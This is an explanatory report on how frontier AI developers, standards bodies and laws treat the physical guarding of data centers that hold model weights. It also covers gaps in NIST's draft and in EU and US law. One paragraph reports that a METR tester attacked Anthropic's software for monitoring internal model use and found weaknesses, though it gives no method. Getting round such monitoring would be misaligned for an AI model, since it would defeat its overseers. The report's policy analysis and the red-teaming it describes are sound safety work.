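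### What Anthropic has said about buildings

Anthropic's published physical security measures have mostly concerned its offices. Its October 2024 plan, which it called non-binding, was to sweep its premises regularly for intruders, search them for hidden listening devices and hire people to attempt break-ins. The sweeps resemble RAND's measures for SL3.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) summarizes the company's physical security as "layered office security, monitoring, and guest management", along with the secure destruction of storage media. The physical attacks the company considered were office break-ins to steal devices or plant bugs, and coercion of employees. The focus on offices made sense for a company that rented its computing power, since an intruder in an office might find a laptop with access to the systems that hold the weights.

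Anthropic's model weights were in other companies' buildings in February 2026, when it sold access to its best model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. It requires such partners to apply equivalent security and gives nine examples, including access approval, penetration testing and protection against insiders. None of the nine involves guards or entry to the building, though the list isn't complete and all three cloud providers do guard their data centers. The February report also lists ten notable controls of Anthropic's own, all of them digital, such as limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights.

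Some Claude models probably have guards of the kind used at intelligence sites. Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. But in February 2026 the most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 ran in ordinary commercial clouds. The weaker model had the strictest protection, presumably because the government was protecting its own secrets rather than Anthropic's weights.

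### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other leading American developers have also published safety frameworks. The statements below date from 2024 and 2025, and companies often revise these documents, so their current plans may be stricter or looser.

OpenAI came closest to describing a guarded site. In a May 2024 post, it said it expected AI data centers to need fortification, constant monitoring, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and two-person rules, which resemble RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5. But the post was a call for research and investment, and OpenAI gave no date for adopting these measures at its own sites. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework includes physical and data center security among the layers of defense for its more dangerous models but does not describe any guards.

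Google DeepMind relied most directly on RAND's scale. In September 2025 it recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that speed up AI research, up to SL4 for those that could fully automate it. A standard cloud data center already meets RAND's guarding requirement for SL2, so the recommendation would have changed guarding little until a model could greatly speed up AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argued that strict security does much less good if only one developer adopts it.

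Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model with critical risks, limit access to it to a small number of experts, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition could exclude almost any expensive measure. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor", a claim close to Anthropic's for ASL-3.

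Better protection for released models may also come too late. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use only internally, argues that security doesn't match what the most advanced of these models can do. A developer often has a new model for weeks or months before the public hears of it. If the developer adds guards only at release, a thief who knows about the model can try to steal it before then.

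### NIST's draft stops at the computers

The US government has begun to write security standards for AI data centers, but not yet for their guards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security sites. A year later, Guo and Tomlinson published NIST's draft, SP 800-239, which covers the "computing environment". It places the site perimeter, the building and the personnel "beyond the scope of this document" and leaves them to a separate initiative.

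For brevity, Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. A company could later truthfully claim to follow NIST's guidance on AI data center security even if its site were poorly guarded.

Private companies can choose whether to use NIST's AI draft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that it could still become compulsory for some of them. Earlier NIST publications have been incorporated into government contracts, including SP 800-53, the agency's catalog of controls. NIST took comments on the AI draft until September 25. It may address guards later, since it listed "physical and personnel security" among the topics of a workshop on AI data centers.

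Until then, developers can borrow existing rules. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested starting from the strictest of the three standard sets of controls in NIST's catalog, the set for high-impact systems. This is a low starting point for guards, because the set lets an organization control its entrances with either guards or devices such as card readers. The catalog lists round-the-clock guards at chosen entrances as an optional control outside that set. Developers can also draw on RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, which recommends "badge and biometric systems, guards, and surveillance" to control access. Neither source binds a private developer unless a contract or regulator requires it to comply.

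The foundation's main finding was that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. Operators therefore either treat their sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, and there is no consistent way to assess the result. The analysis covers only sites where a single company owns everything and trains its own models. Many weights are in shared clouds, where responsibilities are probably even harder to establish.

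### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring physical protection for model weights.

| Text | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their "physical infrastructure" | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Only necessary staff may enter data centers and other sensitive workplaces, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorized devices | Voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it complies with the act |
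| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers how the developer secures unreleased weights | Binding on large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, broadly like California's | Binding from January 1, 2027 |
| US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | A Defense Department framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys | Binding on the department, and on suppliers once it is in their contracts |

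The security measures in the European code are roughly those that RAND recommends at SL3. Each developer defines which attackers it means to stop, and its list must include insiders and non-state outsiders but can leave out foreign states. A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose, so cameras and locks might be acceptable instead of extra guards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, but Article 55 still applies to it if it offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU.

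"Adequate" is vague and will probably remain so until regulators or courts apply it to a real site. The act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The threat of such a fine should be enough to get a company to hire guards if the Commission decides that Article 55 requires them.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, which makes the company's own statements enforceable, but it doesn't set a standard of security. A developer that wrote "armed guards at all times" into its framework could face a penalty if it stopped providing them. Its lawyers therefore have a good reason to prefer a phrase like "appropriate physical controls". Anthropic keeps its response to SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have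 to use the law's terms.

California's law requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A covert theft by a foreign intelligence service might never lead to either, so these reports may not show how often guards or other defenses fail.

None of the texts in the table specifies a number of guards, requires them to be armed or sets a response time. No US federal law appears to require guards at a private site because it holds frontier weights, whereas the rules for nuclear plants require guards to protect nuclear fuel. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers and to require the tenants to follow physical and cyber security standards. President Trump revoked the order that July, the same day his administration published the AI Action Plan.

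The plan calls for data centers that can resist the most capable states, but only where the government runs AI on its most sensitive data. That part of the plan does not cover a commercial data center that holds no government data, even if its weights are more capable. The defense authorization act similarly concerns the security of AI that the Defense Department buys. Its framework could raise the standard of guarding at a developer's other sites only if the developer found it simpler to apply one standard everywhere.

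### What outsiders cannot check

A passer-by can see whether a data center has a fence and a guardhouse, but not how many guards are on duty at night or how long they take to reach the data hall. Companies have good reason to keep these details secret, since they would help an attacker plan, but the secrecy also hides poor guarding from outsiders.

Anthropic discloses a good deal but withholds some details from the public. According to the commentary on the August risk report, the company redacted its caveats on six of ten security controls and didn't reveal which six. It also removes details from the public version of its roadmap. All full-time employees can read the full version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who help choose the board. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may therefore know more about the company's plans than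 a legislator does.

Security certificates give limited assurance that a developer is prepared for a physical attack. In 2025 Anthropic held several that require outside audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. The Foundation for American Innovation found that these standards were not designed for AI training. An ISO 27001 auditor checks that a company has assessed its own risks and applied the controls it chose, so a company that has ruled hostile states out of scope can pass without preparing for an armed raid.

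Outsiders have tested some of Anthropic's other defenses more directly. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models. The tester found several new weaknesses, and the company fixed some of them. In a similar test of a data center, a hired team would try to get in and time the guards' response. The developer could then publish who ran the test, which kind of attacker the team imitated and whether the guards arrived in time, without revealing the number of guards or their hours.

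A developer choosing the attacker for such a test would be tempted to choose a weak one. In May, Anthropic wrote that the right way to govern the most advanced AI might be closer to nuclear or financial regulation than to current rules for software. Under nuclear-style regulation, the regulator would choose the attacker. Anthropic has moved partway toward such oversight by agreeing to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information. It set a deadline of December 15, 2026, for proposing how governments could support such access. Evaluators with access only to models and documents could read the guards' instructions but not check whether the guards follow them. That would require site visits, preferably unannounced.
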